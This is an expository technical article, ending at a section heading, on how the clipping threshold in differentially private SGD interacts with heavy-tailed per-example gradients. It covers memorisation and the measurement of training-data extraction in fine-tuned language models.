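# Gradient clipping under heavy tails in differentially private language-model training, and its effect on training-data extraction

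## How does private training limit what one record can teach a model?

Differentially private training trains a machine-learning model so that no single record in the training data can change it much. Companies and researchers use it for personal records such as emails, medical notes and chat logs. At every training step, the standard method limits how far any one record can move the model, then adds enough random noise to hide a movement of that size. Someone has to choose this limit, which is called the clipping threshold.

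The choice of clipping threshold matters more than usual for language models. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text given the text so far, and it can memorize individual passages as well as learn general patterns. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on the result. Given the opening words and the first few digits, the network completed the number. A one-off secret like this is an unusual record, and if unusual records produce much larger gradients than ordinary ones, the threshold mostly determines how much the model learns from them.

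### Fine-tuning, loss and gradients

A model's behaviour depends on up to hundreds of billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. Pretraining sets them using a very large general corpus. Fine-tuning then adjusts them using a smaller, often private, body of text to suit the model to a task.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small set of added ones. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a layer that originally computed $\theta_0 x$ from its input $x$ now computes $\theta_0 x + \theta_B\theta_A x$, where $\theta_A$ has only $r$ rows and $\theta_B$ only $r$ columns. For a square layer 4,096 wide with $r = 8$, this leaves about 65,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters on GPT-3, which has 175 billion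 parameters.

Training reduces a penalty called the loss. For text, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word), summed or averaged over the record. A token's loss is 0.7 if its predicted probability was one half and 13.8 if it was one in a million.

The gradient of the loss has one entry per trained weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving the weights slightly against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Ordinary training averages the gradient over a batch of records, takes a small step against that average, and repeats this many thousands of times. A per-example gradient is the gradient for one record. Its direction determines which mix of weight changes would fit the record better, and its length, or norm, determines how strongly the record pulls on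 the weights.

### The guarantee

Dwork and co-authors introduced differential privacy in 2006, for queries to databases. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

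Adding or removing one customer's record can multiply the probability of any outcome, such as the trained model completing her name with her phone number, by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small slack $\delta$. The factor is 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$, 7.4 at $\varepsilon = 2$ and about 3,000 at $\varepsilon = 8$. The pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean more privacy. Engineers usually set $\delta$ below one divided by the number of records. In the practical guide *How to DP-fy ML*, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) call a guarantee with $\varepsilon \le 1$ strong and one with $\varepsilon \le 10$ reasonable. Above 10, they don't consider the guarantee alone sufficient evidence of anonymity.

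The privacy guarantee in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) holds even against an adversary who has the trained weights, knows the training method and may control all the other records.

The privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record, called the privacy unit, and text has no natural unit. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) treats a table and its written description as one record in one task, and a dialogue history and its reply as one record in another. The fine-tuning runs in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) protect 512-token sequences in one setting and whole Wikipedia documents in another. The same epsilon gives a weaker guarantee when the unit is smaller. For example, if the unit is one email and someone wrote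 two hundred of the emails in a dataset, the guarantee for all two hundred together is much weaker than the guarantee for each one.

Repetition weakens the guarantee in the same way. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained privately from the first step, has a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ per 1,024-token sequence. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the data pipeline could pack several documents into one sequence or split one document across several, and it could draw a single document up to seven times. Repeated sequences count as separate units. Under the standard rule for groups of records, the guarantee for seven copies of a sequence together weakens to $\varepsilon \le 14$, with a larger $\delta$.

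### One step of DP-SGD

Abadi and colleagues set out DP-SGD, the algorithm that most of the field still uses. It is named after stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary method of training on small random batches. One step goes as follows.

1. Sample a batch. Each of the $N$ records enters it independently with probability $q$, the sampling rate, so the expected batch size is $B = qN$.
2. Compute the per-example gradient $g_i$ of each record in the batch.
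3. Clip each one: replace $g_i$ by $\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min(1, C/\|g_i\|)$, where $C$ is the clipping threshold. A gradient shorter than $C$ stays as it is. A longer one shrinks to length $C$ and keeps its direction.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum, with standard deviation $\sigma C$. The number $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by $B$ and move the weights against the result, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ sets.

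In one line,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big).$$

Many language-model experiments feed the same noisy average into Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the name DP-SGD for both versions, with and without Adam.

Step 3 is the most demanding, because standard software adds gradients together without building each one separately. Li and colleagues avoided much of the extra memory use with "ghost clipping", which computes each gradient's length without constructing the gradient but requires one more backward pass through the network.

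VaultGemma was trained with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences. One sequence can move the gradient sum by at most $C$, while the noise, spread over roughly a billion weights, has a total length near $19{,}000\,C$. Half a million clipped gradients all pointing the same way would add up to about $518{,}000\,C$, so a pattern common to many sequences can exceed the noise even though one sequence's contribution is hard to detect. An adversary who knows a record's gradient can detect it more easily by measuring only along its direction, where the noise has a standard deviation of $0.614\,C$ and the record contributes up to $C$. Random sampling gives further protection against this adversary, who doesn't know which batches contained the record.

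### Why epsilon does not depend on the threshold

It is tempting to read a low threshold as a strong guarantee. It isn't one, and the reason takes one line of algebra. Write the noise as $\sigma C z$, with $z$ a standard Gaussian vector. Then

$$\sum_i \bar g_i + \sigma C z = C\Big(\sum_i \frac{\bar g_i}{C} + \sigma z\Big).$$

For any $C$, each record contributes a vector of length at most 1 inside the brackets, and the noise there has standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying by the $C$ outside reveals nothing about the data, because $C$ is a public constant.

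To bound the privacy loss of one step, Abadi and colleagues compare the noise distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ with a mixture in which a record shifts the noise by one unit with probability $q$. They then add up the loss over $T$ steps. With $q = 0.01$, $\sigma = 4$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the result is $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$, whether $C$ is 0.1 or 1,000. An older accounting method gives 9.34 for the same run. Epsilon is therefore an upper bound that better analysis can lower without any change to the model.

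Privacy analyses of DP-SGD standardly treat the clipping norm $C$ as separate from the privacy guarantee. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) states that the clipping norm "only affects the convergence, not the privacy", and *Lap2* (2026) describes DP-SGD as keeping clipping separate from privacy accounting. VaultGemma's published table of training settings lists the steps, batch size, noise multiplier, epsilon and delta, but not $C$.

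For the guarantee to hold, though, the noise must scale with $C$, and the choice of $C$ must not itself leak information. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that some papers report the absolute noise level, which is the noise multiplier times $C$. Holding that number fixed while raising $C$ from 1 to 10 cuts the noise multiplier tenfold and badly weakens the guarantee. Trying several thresholds on the private data and keeping the best one also uses some of the privacy budget. Many papers leave this out of the stated epsilon, as Hu and colleagues do for their own tuning.

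### Three gradients

The clipping threshold changes how much each record influences the model relative to the others. Suppose a batch contains three records with gradients of length 0.5, 1 and 40, and the noise multiplier is 1.

| Threshold | Lengths after clipping | Largest record's share of the summed lengths | Noise (standard deviation per entry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C = 50$ | 0.5, 1, 40 | 96% | 50 |
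| $C = 1$ | 0.5, 1, 1 | 40% | 1 |
| $C = 0.1$ | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 33% | 0.1 |

All three rows have the same epsilon. At $C = 50$, no gradients are clipped and the third record dominates the update. The noise is a hundred times the length of the first record's gradient and swamps it. At $C = 0.1$, all three gradients are clipped to the same length, which equals the noise level, so the records contribute equally. A larger learning rate can make up for the smaller updates.

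The outlier's signal changes little relative to the noise, from 0.8 of a standard deviation in the first row to 1 in the other two, while the signal from ordinary records improves as the threshold falls. But a low threshold discards information about gradient length, so the average clipped gradient may point away from the true average. This error has to be weighed against the noise.

To keep training stable, non-private deep learning often clips gradients after averaging them, but this would not limit one record's share of the update. If the three gradients pointed the same way, their average would have length 13.8, and shrinking it to length 1 would still leave the third record contributing 96% of it.

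### Memorisation and how to measure it

Researchers use the word memorisation in several senses. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of the subject, adopt a causal definition due to Feldman. Train the model many times with record $i$ and many times without it, then compare its average performance on that same record:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \mathbb{E}[\text{performance on } i \text{, trained with } i] - \mathbb{E}[\text{performance on } i \text{, trained without } i].$$

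Including a rare record in training tends to make a model much better at predicting it, because little else in the data helps. Differential privacy limits how much including any one record can change the likely results of training. This kind of memorisation is different from overfitting, which begins when performance on fresh data starts to get worse. Carlini and colleagues found that their networks memorised random strings long before that stage.

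Averaging over many training runs is expensive, so in practice people often plant a canary, an artificial secret placed in the training data. Carlini and colleagues inserted "The random number is 281265017" into a training set and then ranked all $10^9$ nine-digit versions of the sentence by the probability that the model gave them. The canary came first, about fifteen times as likely as the runner-up, which differed from it in one digit. Their score, exposure, is

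$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank}),$$

where $|R|$ is the number of possible secrets. Here the maximum is about 30. A string that was never in the training data has a median exposure of 1. The formula is still current: the fine-tuning experiments in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) use it because comparing likelihoods can catch slight increases that tests on generated text miss.

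A secret can have high exposure without the model writing it out. In the same experiment, the most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0, while the canary began with 2. A user who accepted the model's top suggestion each time would never have reached the canary, though a smarter search could.

Verbatim extraction means getting a model to output a training string exactly. In membership inference, a different attack, the adversary already holds a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. The usual test for extraction, called discoverable extraction, gives the model the text preceding the string (often 50 tokens) and has it pick the likeliest token at each step. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines success on this test as an exact match with the true continuation. Because real systems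 usually sample tokens according to their probabilities, *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) introduced a graded version, in which a string with probability $p_s$ per attempt appears at least once in $n$ attempts with probability $1 - (1 - p_s)^n$.

A successful extraction shows that a string was in the training data, but a string can be in the training data without being extractable, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues took the 1,000 records that their attack scored as most likely to be in one model's training data. Of these, 713 were in it, but even the easiest of them to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance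 of success.

Extraction results also need a comparison, because a model can produce a string that it never memorised. The baseline guess probability is the chance of success without any access to the model. For a random nine-digit number it is one in a billion, but natural text has no such simple figure. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore tested a 32-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. For ten-token completions, the model was correct on 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. For fifty-token completions, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

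The same researchers distinguish memorised text from text that someone could realistically extract. By their measure, a 70-billion-parameter model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it would reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

### Accuracy, guarantee and leakage

Changing $C$ can make a model better or worse at its task, and may affect what an attacker can recover, without changing epsilon. Anyone can calculate epsilon before training starts, but measuring accuracy requires testing the model on new data, and measuring leakage requires attacking the trained model.

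Accuracy tends to fall as the privacy guarantee tightens. On a handwriting-recognition task, Abadi and colleagues reached 97% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8$, 95% at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 90% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, compared with 98.3% without private training.

Models trained at the same epsilon can leak very different amounts. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned language models many times at the same epsilon, varying the batch size, number of steps and learning rate while holding the clipping threshold $C$ fixed, and kept only the models that had learned the task well. At $\varepsilon = 8$, some versions of a 7-billion-parameter model leaked more than 80% of the test secrets, which were facts about fictional authors, while others leaked very few. Training that clips gradients but adds no noise has no finite epsilon, so measured leakage is the only evidence of how much such a model reveals.

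## Are the per-example gradients of language models heavy-tailed?

The gradient lengths in the earlier example (0.5, 1 and 40) were hypothetical, but real text datasets probably do contain a few records with much longer gradients than the rest, because a model's errors concentrate on text it can't predict. Many theorems about clipping start from the stronger assumption that the variance of the gradients may be infinite. There is little evidence for this in language models. Most of it comes from measurements of the noise in batch averages for one model early in pretraining, whereas DP-SGD clips the gradients of single records.

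### What counts as a heavy tail

Moments are one measure of how heavy a tail is. The $p$-th moment of a random length $X$ is the average of $X^p$, and a finite variance requires a finite second moment. In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) assume only that some moment with $p$ between 1 and 2 is finite. They call the noise heavy-tailed when $p < 2$, in which case the variance may be infinite.

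Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees*, use a slightly looser condition that limits the tail directly: for some scale $s$ and every $u > 0$,

$$\Pr[X > u] \le (s/u)^p.$$

The Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, equals this limit whenever $u$ exceeds $s$. With $p = 1.5$, its mean is $3s$ and its variance is infinite. Its 1.5th moment is also infinite, so a theorem that requires a finite $p$th moment applies only for $p$ below 1.5, which gives a worse rate.

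Sub-Weibull tails are a milder family. They satisfy

$$\Pr[X > u] \le 2\exp\!\big(-(u/s)^{1/\theta}\big),$$

where $\theta = 1/2$ corresponds to a Gaussian tail, $\theta = 1$ to an exponential one, and larger values to heavier tails. Every moment is finite whatever the value of $\theta$. Gradients can therefore be heavy-tailed in this sense, with $\theta = 2$ for instance, and still have an ordinary finite variance.

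The table gives the chance of exceeding a multiple of the scale $s$, taking $\exp(-(u/s)^{1/\theta})$ as the exact tail in the first three rows.

| Tail | Above $10s$ | Above $100s$ | Above $1{,}000s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 1/2$ (Gaussian) | $4 \times 10^{-44}$ | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| $\theta = 1$ (exponential) | 0.005% | $4 \times 10^{-44}$ | effectively 0 |
| $\theta = 2$ | 4% | 0.005% | $2 \times 10^{-14}$ |
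| Pareto, $p = 1.5$ | 3% | 0.1% | 0.003% |

The last two rows are nearly equal at $10s$, although only one of the distributions has a finite variance. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 records, the Pareto tail would put about ten records above $100s$ and the $\theta = 2$ tail would usually put none there, so there are only a handful of records with which to tell the two apart.

The per-example gradients of a fixed language model cannot have infinite variance. The vocabulary and the maximum record length are both finite, so there are finitely many possible records, and their gradient norms have a maximum. Zhang and colleagues concede that the variance may be finite in practice, but argue that it can still be too large to be useful. The infinite-variance assumption is best read as a claim about how the tail behaves over the range of gradient norms that occur in training.

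### Batch noise is not what DP-SGD clips

Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the average gradient of a small batch and the gradient over the whole dataset,

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} g_i - \nabla F\Big\|,$$

where $\nabla F$ is the whole-dataset gradient. DP-SGD clips each $g_i$ before any averaging, and averaging changes the tail. If the per-example gradients have finite variance, averaging 1,000 of them narrows the spread about 32-fold and pushes its shape towards a Gaussian, which can hide a few extreme records. For a Pareto-like tail with $p = 1.5$, the same averaging narrows the spread only about tenfold, and the tail keeps its exponent. Heavy-tailed batch noise is thus a sign of very uneven records, but well-behaved batch noise is weak evidence that the records are even.

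Their main comparison was between an untrained BERT, an early transformer language model, on Wikipedia and books, and an untrained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. ResNet-50's noise was well concentrated, and its estimated variance settled as the sample grew. BERT's noise had a long right tail, and its estimated variance still hadn't settled at ten million samples. The BERT histogram looked like samples from a known infinite-variance distribution, but that similarity doesn't provide a value for $p$.

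This result transfers poorly to private fine-tuning, which starts from a pretrained model, because Zhang and colleagues also found that BERT's gradient noise became more concentrated during training, while the image model's hardly changed. The tail at initialisation cannot come from rare words being harder to predict, since an untrained network assigns nearly every word the same probability.

The way gradient noise is measured can also affect whether it appears heavy-tailed. Some earlier researchers estimated tails from the deviations of individual weights, but Zhang and colleagues found that the noise in one of their examples was well concentrated when treated as a single vector. Clipping in DP-SGD depends on the length of the whole vector.

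Later work has not settled whether per-example gradients are heavy-tailed. In *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025) treat batch gradients as approximately Gaussian and cite other observations in support. Nekrasova and colleagues (October 2026) still cite studies from 2019 and 2020 as evidence of heavy-tailed noise in deep learning, and their own experiments use artificial Pareto noise.

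### Why unusual text pulls hard

The best reason to expect uneven gradients comes from the loss itself. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If $P_i$ is the predicted probability of token $i$ and $y$ is the token that actually came next, then, as *Memory Dial* (2026) sets out, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit $z_i$ is

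$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = P_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the true token and 0 for all others. The gradient at the logits is the predicted distribution minus the correct answer. Its length lies between $1 - P_y$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - P_y)$. A token that the model expected with 99% probability produces a gradient of about 0.01, and one it gave a one-in-ten chance produces about 1, roughly a hundred times as much.

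The lower limit on the gradient then levels off. When the predicted probability falls from one in ten to one in a million, the loss rises from 2.3 to 13.8, but the limit rises only from 0.9 to 1.0. A low predicted probability can make a record stand out from well-predicted text, but it can't by itself produce an unbounded tail.

The rest of the network can amplify the difference. For a linear layer, the weight gradient at one position is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal from later layers, so its length is the product of their lengths. The error signal has passed through many layers, each of which may stretch or shrink it. Products of many varying factors tend to have long right tails, which makes something like a sub-Weibull tail with $\theta$ above 1 plausible for per-example gradients, though the network's structure alone doesn't determine the exponent.

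Language models often assign low probability to the word that comes next because many words are rare. Natural language roughly follows Zipf's law, under which the $k$-th most common word appears with frequency proportional to $1/k$. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the most common would make up about 9% of the text and the ten-thousandth would appear about once in 114,000 words. A model sees few training examples of such rare words and often predicts them badly.

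A token's rarity can still differ from how hard it is to predict. The second half of an unusual surname may be easy to predict from the first half, while a phone number consists of ten very common symbols in an order nobody could guess. Until a model has memorised a random number, it can give the correct digit a probability of at most one in ten on average, so nearly every digit produces a gradient at the logits close to the maximum size.

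### Rare words can lose even when their gradients are large

A large gradient for one record doesn't mean that rare text dominates training. Zhang and colleagues proposed heavy-tailed noise as one reason Adam trains language models faster than plain gradient descent. *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023) recounts that Kunstner and co-authors then found that Adam kept its advantage when every step used the full dataset, which removes sampling noise. They later traced the advantage to uneven class frequencies (in language modelling, each possible next token is a class).

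Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer (2025), in *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance*, extended this analysis to private training. In a linear model with Zipf-like classes, the average gradient for the weights belonging to class $k$ is approximately

$$(1 - P)\,\pi_k\,\bar{x}_k,$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class, $\pi_k$ is the fraction of records in class $k$, and $\bar{x}_k$ is their average input. The curvature of the loss shrinks with $\pi_k$ as well. A learning rate small enough to keep the common classes stable is then too small for the rare ones.

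Per-example clipping doesn't fix this. It limits the size of each record's gradient, but records of the same class have gradients that point in similar directions, so the clipped gradients still add up in proportion to the number of records in the class.

Tang and colleagues tested the argument on 8,192 synthetic records in 255 classes, with $C = 1$ and a noise multiplier of 10. Clipping shortened every gradient to length 1, so the eight records of one of the rarest classes could contribute at most 8 to the sum, less than the noise's standard deviation of 10 in a single coordinate. The 1,024 records of the most common class could contribute up to 1,024. Private gradient descent reached 100% training accuracy on the most common class and 0% on classes with 128 records. On classes with eight records, its final loss was 6.7, worse than the 5.5 from uniform guessing.

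Adam normally compensates for differences in gradient size by dividing each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. In private training, the added noise makes up most of that estimate, so Adam scales common and rare classes almost alike. DP-AdamBC corrects this by first subtracting the known noise variance. It reached 47% accuracy on the classes with 128 records, compared with 36% for ordinary private Adam, and its accuracy on the rarest classes was 9.5%. On the most common class, it was less accurate than ordinary private Adam, at 87.5%.

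The "heavy tail" in this work is in the class frequencies. All the gradients had the same length after clipping, and the model still failed to learn the rare classes. The experiment is also simpler than language modelling because each record had a single label, whereas a text record contains hundreds of next-token predictions, so common and rare words share one clipped gradient.

### What per-example measurements show

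Most direct measurements of per-example gradients come from image models. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-9 classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, after giving 10% of the images wrong labels. While the network was fitting the mislabelled images, they together contributed as large a gradient as all the correctly labelled ones. Since there were nine times as many correctly labelled images, Maini and colleagues concluded that a mislabelled image has a gradient about ten times as long.

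The "ten times" figure depends on how closely the gradients within each group align. If the group totals are equal, the ratio is nine when the gradients all point the same way, and three when their directions are unrelated, because each total then grows only with the square root of the group's size. The mislabelled images have larger gradients in both cases, but the figure is inferred from group totals, which don't show the shape of the tail.

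Gradient lengths also change during training. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) plots them by layer for individual CIFAR-10 images as a convolutional network is trained with differential privacy. The lengths were low in every layer at first and later rose in the layers near the input. The paper reports similar evidence from fine-tuning language models, and uses it to argue against fixed clipping thresholds for each layer.

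Gradient lengths also depend on the privacy setting. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) tracks them in ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, as it learns to classify scenes over eight epochs (passes through the data). The whole distribution shifts towards longer gradients as epsilon falls, whether the clipping threshold is very low (0.1) or high (42). More noise leaves the model with larger errors, which produce longer gradients. Measurements from a non-private run may therefore be a poor guide to choosing a threshold for a private one.

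Language-model researchers could borrow a method from *DP-aware AdaLN-Zero* (2026), a study of private diffusion models. It logs the length of every record's gradient during private training and compares the 95th and 99th percentiles between two designs. It also logs gradient lengths separately for the weights that process the conditioning input, because the heavy tails there come from unusual inputs. These percentiles would show whether a language model's gradients vary widely in length, but determining whether their variance is finite would take data from much further into the tail.

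None of these studies fits a tail exponent to per-example gradient lengths in a language model. Planning for a skewed distribution in private fine-tuning would be reasonable, but a specific value such as $p = 1.5$ is still an assumption.

### Record length, padding and LoRA

Text records differ in length, which can make their gradients uneven in a way that doesn't arise with fixed-size images. The effect depends on how engineers combine the token losses. If a record's loss is the sum of its token losses, its gradient grows with the square root of its length when the token gradients point in unrelated directions, and in direct proportion to its length when they all align. Going from 10 tokens to 1,000 then makes the gradient 10 to 100 times larger, even if every token is equally surprising. As a result, a long, predictable report could have its gradient clipped while a short message containing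 a password does not.

Averaging over tokens instead tends to give short records larger gradients. If one surprising token has a gradient of length 50, it contributes 2.5 to the average of a 20-token message and 0.05 to that of a 1,000-token document. A record containing a given secret can therefore have a gradient in the tail or the middle of the distribution, depending on how much text surrounds the secret.

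Padding also distorts gradient sizes. Software often fills short records with blank tokens up to a fixed length so that it can process them together. If the loss ignores the blanks but divides by the padded length, the gradient of a 50-token record padded to 512 tokens is about ten times smaller than if the loss divided by 50. Packing several documents into each sequence, as VaultGemma's data pipeline does, avoids the blanks, but an unusual document then shares one clipped gradient with the unrelated documents in its sequence. The tail measured under one of these conventions may therefore differ under another.

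The biggest gap in the measurements is LoRA fine-tuning on sensitive text such as medical notes or private email. There are reasons to doubt that results for full fine-tuning carry over. If a LoRA layer has input $x$ and $d$ is the error signal arriving at its output, the gradients for its two trained matrices are

$$\nabla_{\theta_B} = d\,(\theta_A x)^\top, \qquad \nabla_{\theta_A} = \theta_B^\top d\,x^\top.$$

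In the standard set-up, $\theta_B$ starts at zero, so the gradient for $\theta_A$ is also zero at first and becomes nonzero only as $\theta_B$ grows. Gradient lengths therefore change during training for reasons unrelated to the text. With $r = 8$, the layer also reduces each input to eight numbers, which only roughly preserve the relative lengths of different inputs. It is an open question whether these effects make the tail lighter or heavier.

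### Do large gradients mark memorised records?

If the records with large gradients were also the ones a model memorises, the clipping threshold would act directly on the text most at risk. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues provide some support for this link in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (2026). They add up each record's gradient over training and find that the total correlates strongly with Feldman's measure of memorisation, which compares models trained with and without the record. Their explanation is that networks learn easily generalised records early, after which those gradients shrink, while the gradients of heavily memorised records stay large for longer.

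However, they differentiate the loss with respect to the input (an image's pixels, for instance), and DP-SGD clips the gradient with respect to the weights. The two are related. If the first layer computes $Wx$ and receives error signal $d$, the input gradient is $W^\top d$ and the weight gradient is $d x^\top$, so

$$\|W^\top d\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|d x^\top\|.$$

A large input gradient therefore implies a large weight gradient unless the weights are large or the input is small, but the converse doesn't hold. The experiments also used image classifiers, and a total over all of training differs from the gradient length that DP-SGD checks at each step.

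The length of an example's gradient in a language model depends heavily on when in training it is measured. Once a model predicts a passage with near certainty, the gradient at the logits is close to zero, so a memorised record may have had a long gradient only while the model was learning it. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) examined an already trained model, the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo, and found that memorised paragraphs had larger gradients than other paragraphs in the lower layers. The overall gradient length could easily hide this difference because it combines all the layers into one number.

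Abdelghafar and colleagues come closest to testing the link with extraction. They score each record by how far its gradient stands out from the others in the batch:

$$\text{GNQ}_j = g_j^\top \Big(\sum_{k \ne j} g_k g_k^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} g_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The score depends on direction as well as length. Suppose nine other gradients of length 1 lie along one line and $\lambda = 1$. A tenth gradient of length 1 scores 0.1 if it lies along the same line and 1 if it is at right angles to it.

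They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on 200 well-known facts and 200 absurd falsehoods, then gave it the first 12 tokens of selected sentences. It completed all 20 of the highest-scoring sentences exactly, and 35 of the top 40. In two random samples of 20, it completed 5 and 9. Part of this gap arises because falsehoods tended to score higher. They made up all of the top 20 and 11 of the 14 sentences completed in the random samples. But the random samples suggest that only about half of the falsehoods were extractable, so the score also ranked the more extractable falsehoods higher.

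In a second test, on a GPT-2 model trained for 100 epochs on news articles, the extraction rate generally rose with the score but fell from nearly 90% in the second-highest group to 70% in the highest. Usynin and colleagues caution that such gradient-based rankings don't directly measure a record's influence on its own prediction. They add that, during training, a mislabelled record is statistically indistinguishable from a useful example of a rare group, so a threshold low enough to suppress mislabelled records will also suppress those useful examples.

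Neither of the GPT-2 experiments tested raw gradient length. Clipping shortens a gradient without changing its direction, so a record whose gradient points in an unusual direction will still stand out after clipping, though less than before.

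## What does theory say the clipping threshold should be?

Zhang and colleagues found heavy-tailed batch noise early in BERT's training, but the tail exponent of per-example gradients in language models remains uncertain. We can still work out how the best threshold would depend on that exponent. For the simplest private task, publishing an average, balancing the information lost to clipping against the noise added for privacy gives a short formula for the threshold. Researchers have extended the formula to convex training problems and, more loosely, to non-convex ones, but it gives poor guidance for a billion-parameter model.

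### Publishing one average

Suppose each of $n$ people contributes one vector with $d$ entries, such as a gradient, and we want to publish the average privately. As in DP-SGD, we clip each vector to length at most $C$, average the results and add Gaussian noise. $C$ affects two errors.

The first is the clipping bias, the difference between the average clipped vector and the true average. Assume that the $p$-th moment of the lengths is at most $M^p$, for some $p > 1$. Clipping changes only the vectors longer than $C$, and it changes each of them by less than its own length. The bias is therefore at most the average of $\|X\|$ with only the long vectors counted. For those vectors $\|X\|/C$ is above 1, so multiplying by $(\|X\|/C)^{p-1}$ can only increase the total:

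$$\text{bias} \le \mathbb{E}\big[\|X\|\,\mathbb{1}\{\|X\| > C\}\big] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\|X\|^p}{C^{p-1}} \le \frac{M^p}{C^{p-1}}.$$

Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, use the same argument to analyse clipping without privacy.

The second error comes from the noise. Swapping one record for another moves the clipped average by at most $2C/n$, so the noise in each entry needs a standard deviation of about $C/(n\varepsilon)$, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The noise vector has $d$ entries, so its length is about $C\sqrt d/(n\varepsilon)$.

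The bias bound falls as $C$ rises, and the noise grows. They are equal at

$$C = M\left(\frac{n\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad \text{where each error is } M\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{n\varepsilon}\right)^{1-1/p}.$$

The table works this out for $M = 1$ and $\sqrt d/(n\varepsilon) = 0.01$.

| Highest bounded moment | Threshold $C$ | Each of the two errors |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 1.5$ (variance may be infinite) | 21.5 | 0.22 |
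| $p = 2$ | 10 | 0.1 |
| $p = 4$ | 3.2 | 0.03 |

Heavier tails call for a larger threshold, and the error is larger even then. If no vector were longer than 1, setting $C = 1$ would remove the bias and leave noise of 0.01. The comparison holds $M$ fixed, but for any one dataset the smallest valid $M$ rises with $p$, so assuming a higher moment doesn't automatically give a better bound.

A badly chosen threshold adds a lot of error. With $p = 2$, the two errors add up to 0.2 at $C = 10$. At $C = 1$ the bias bound alone is 1, and at $C = 100$ the noise alone is 1.

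Epsilon is fixed in the formula, so choosing another threshold lowers accuracy but leaves epsilon unchanged. If $p = 2$ and $M$ stays the same, using four times as many records doubles the best $C$, and using 10,000 times as many weights divides it by ten.

The result can also be expressed as a fraction of vectors to clip. Raising $C$ by a small amount increases the noise by $\sqrt d/(n\varepsilon)$ times that amount, and lowers the bias by at most the fraction of vectors longer than $C$ times the same amount. The two effects cancel when that fraction equals $\sqrt d/(n\varepsilon)$, so the best threshold in the example clips about 1% of the vectors. This version needs no value for $p$, but it requires knowing the distribution of vector lengths.

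### From averages to convex training

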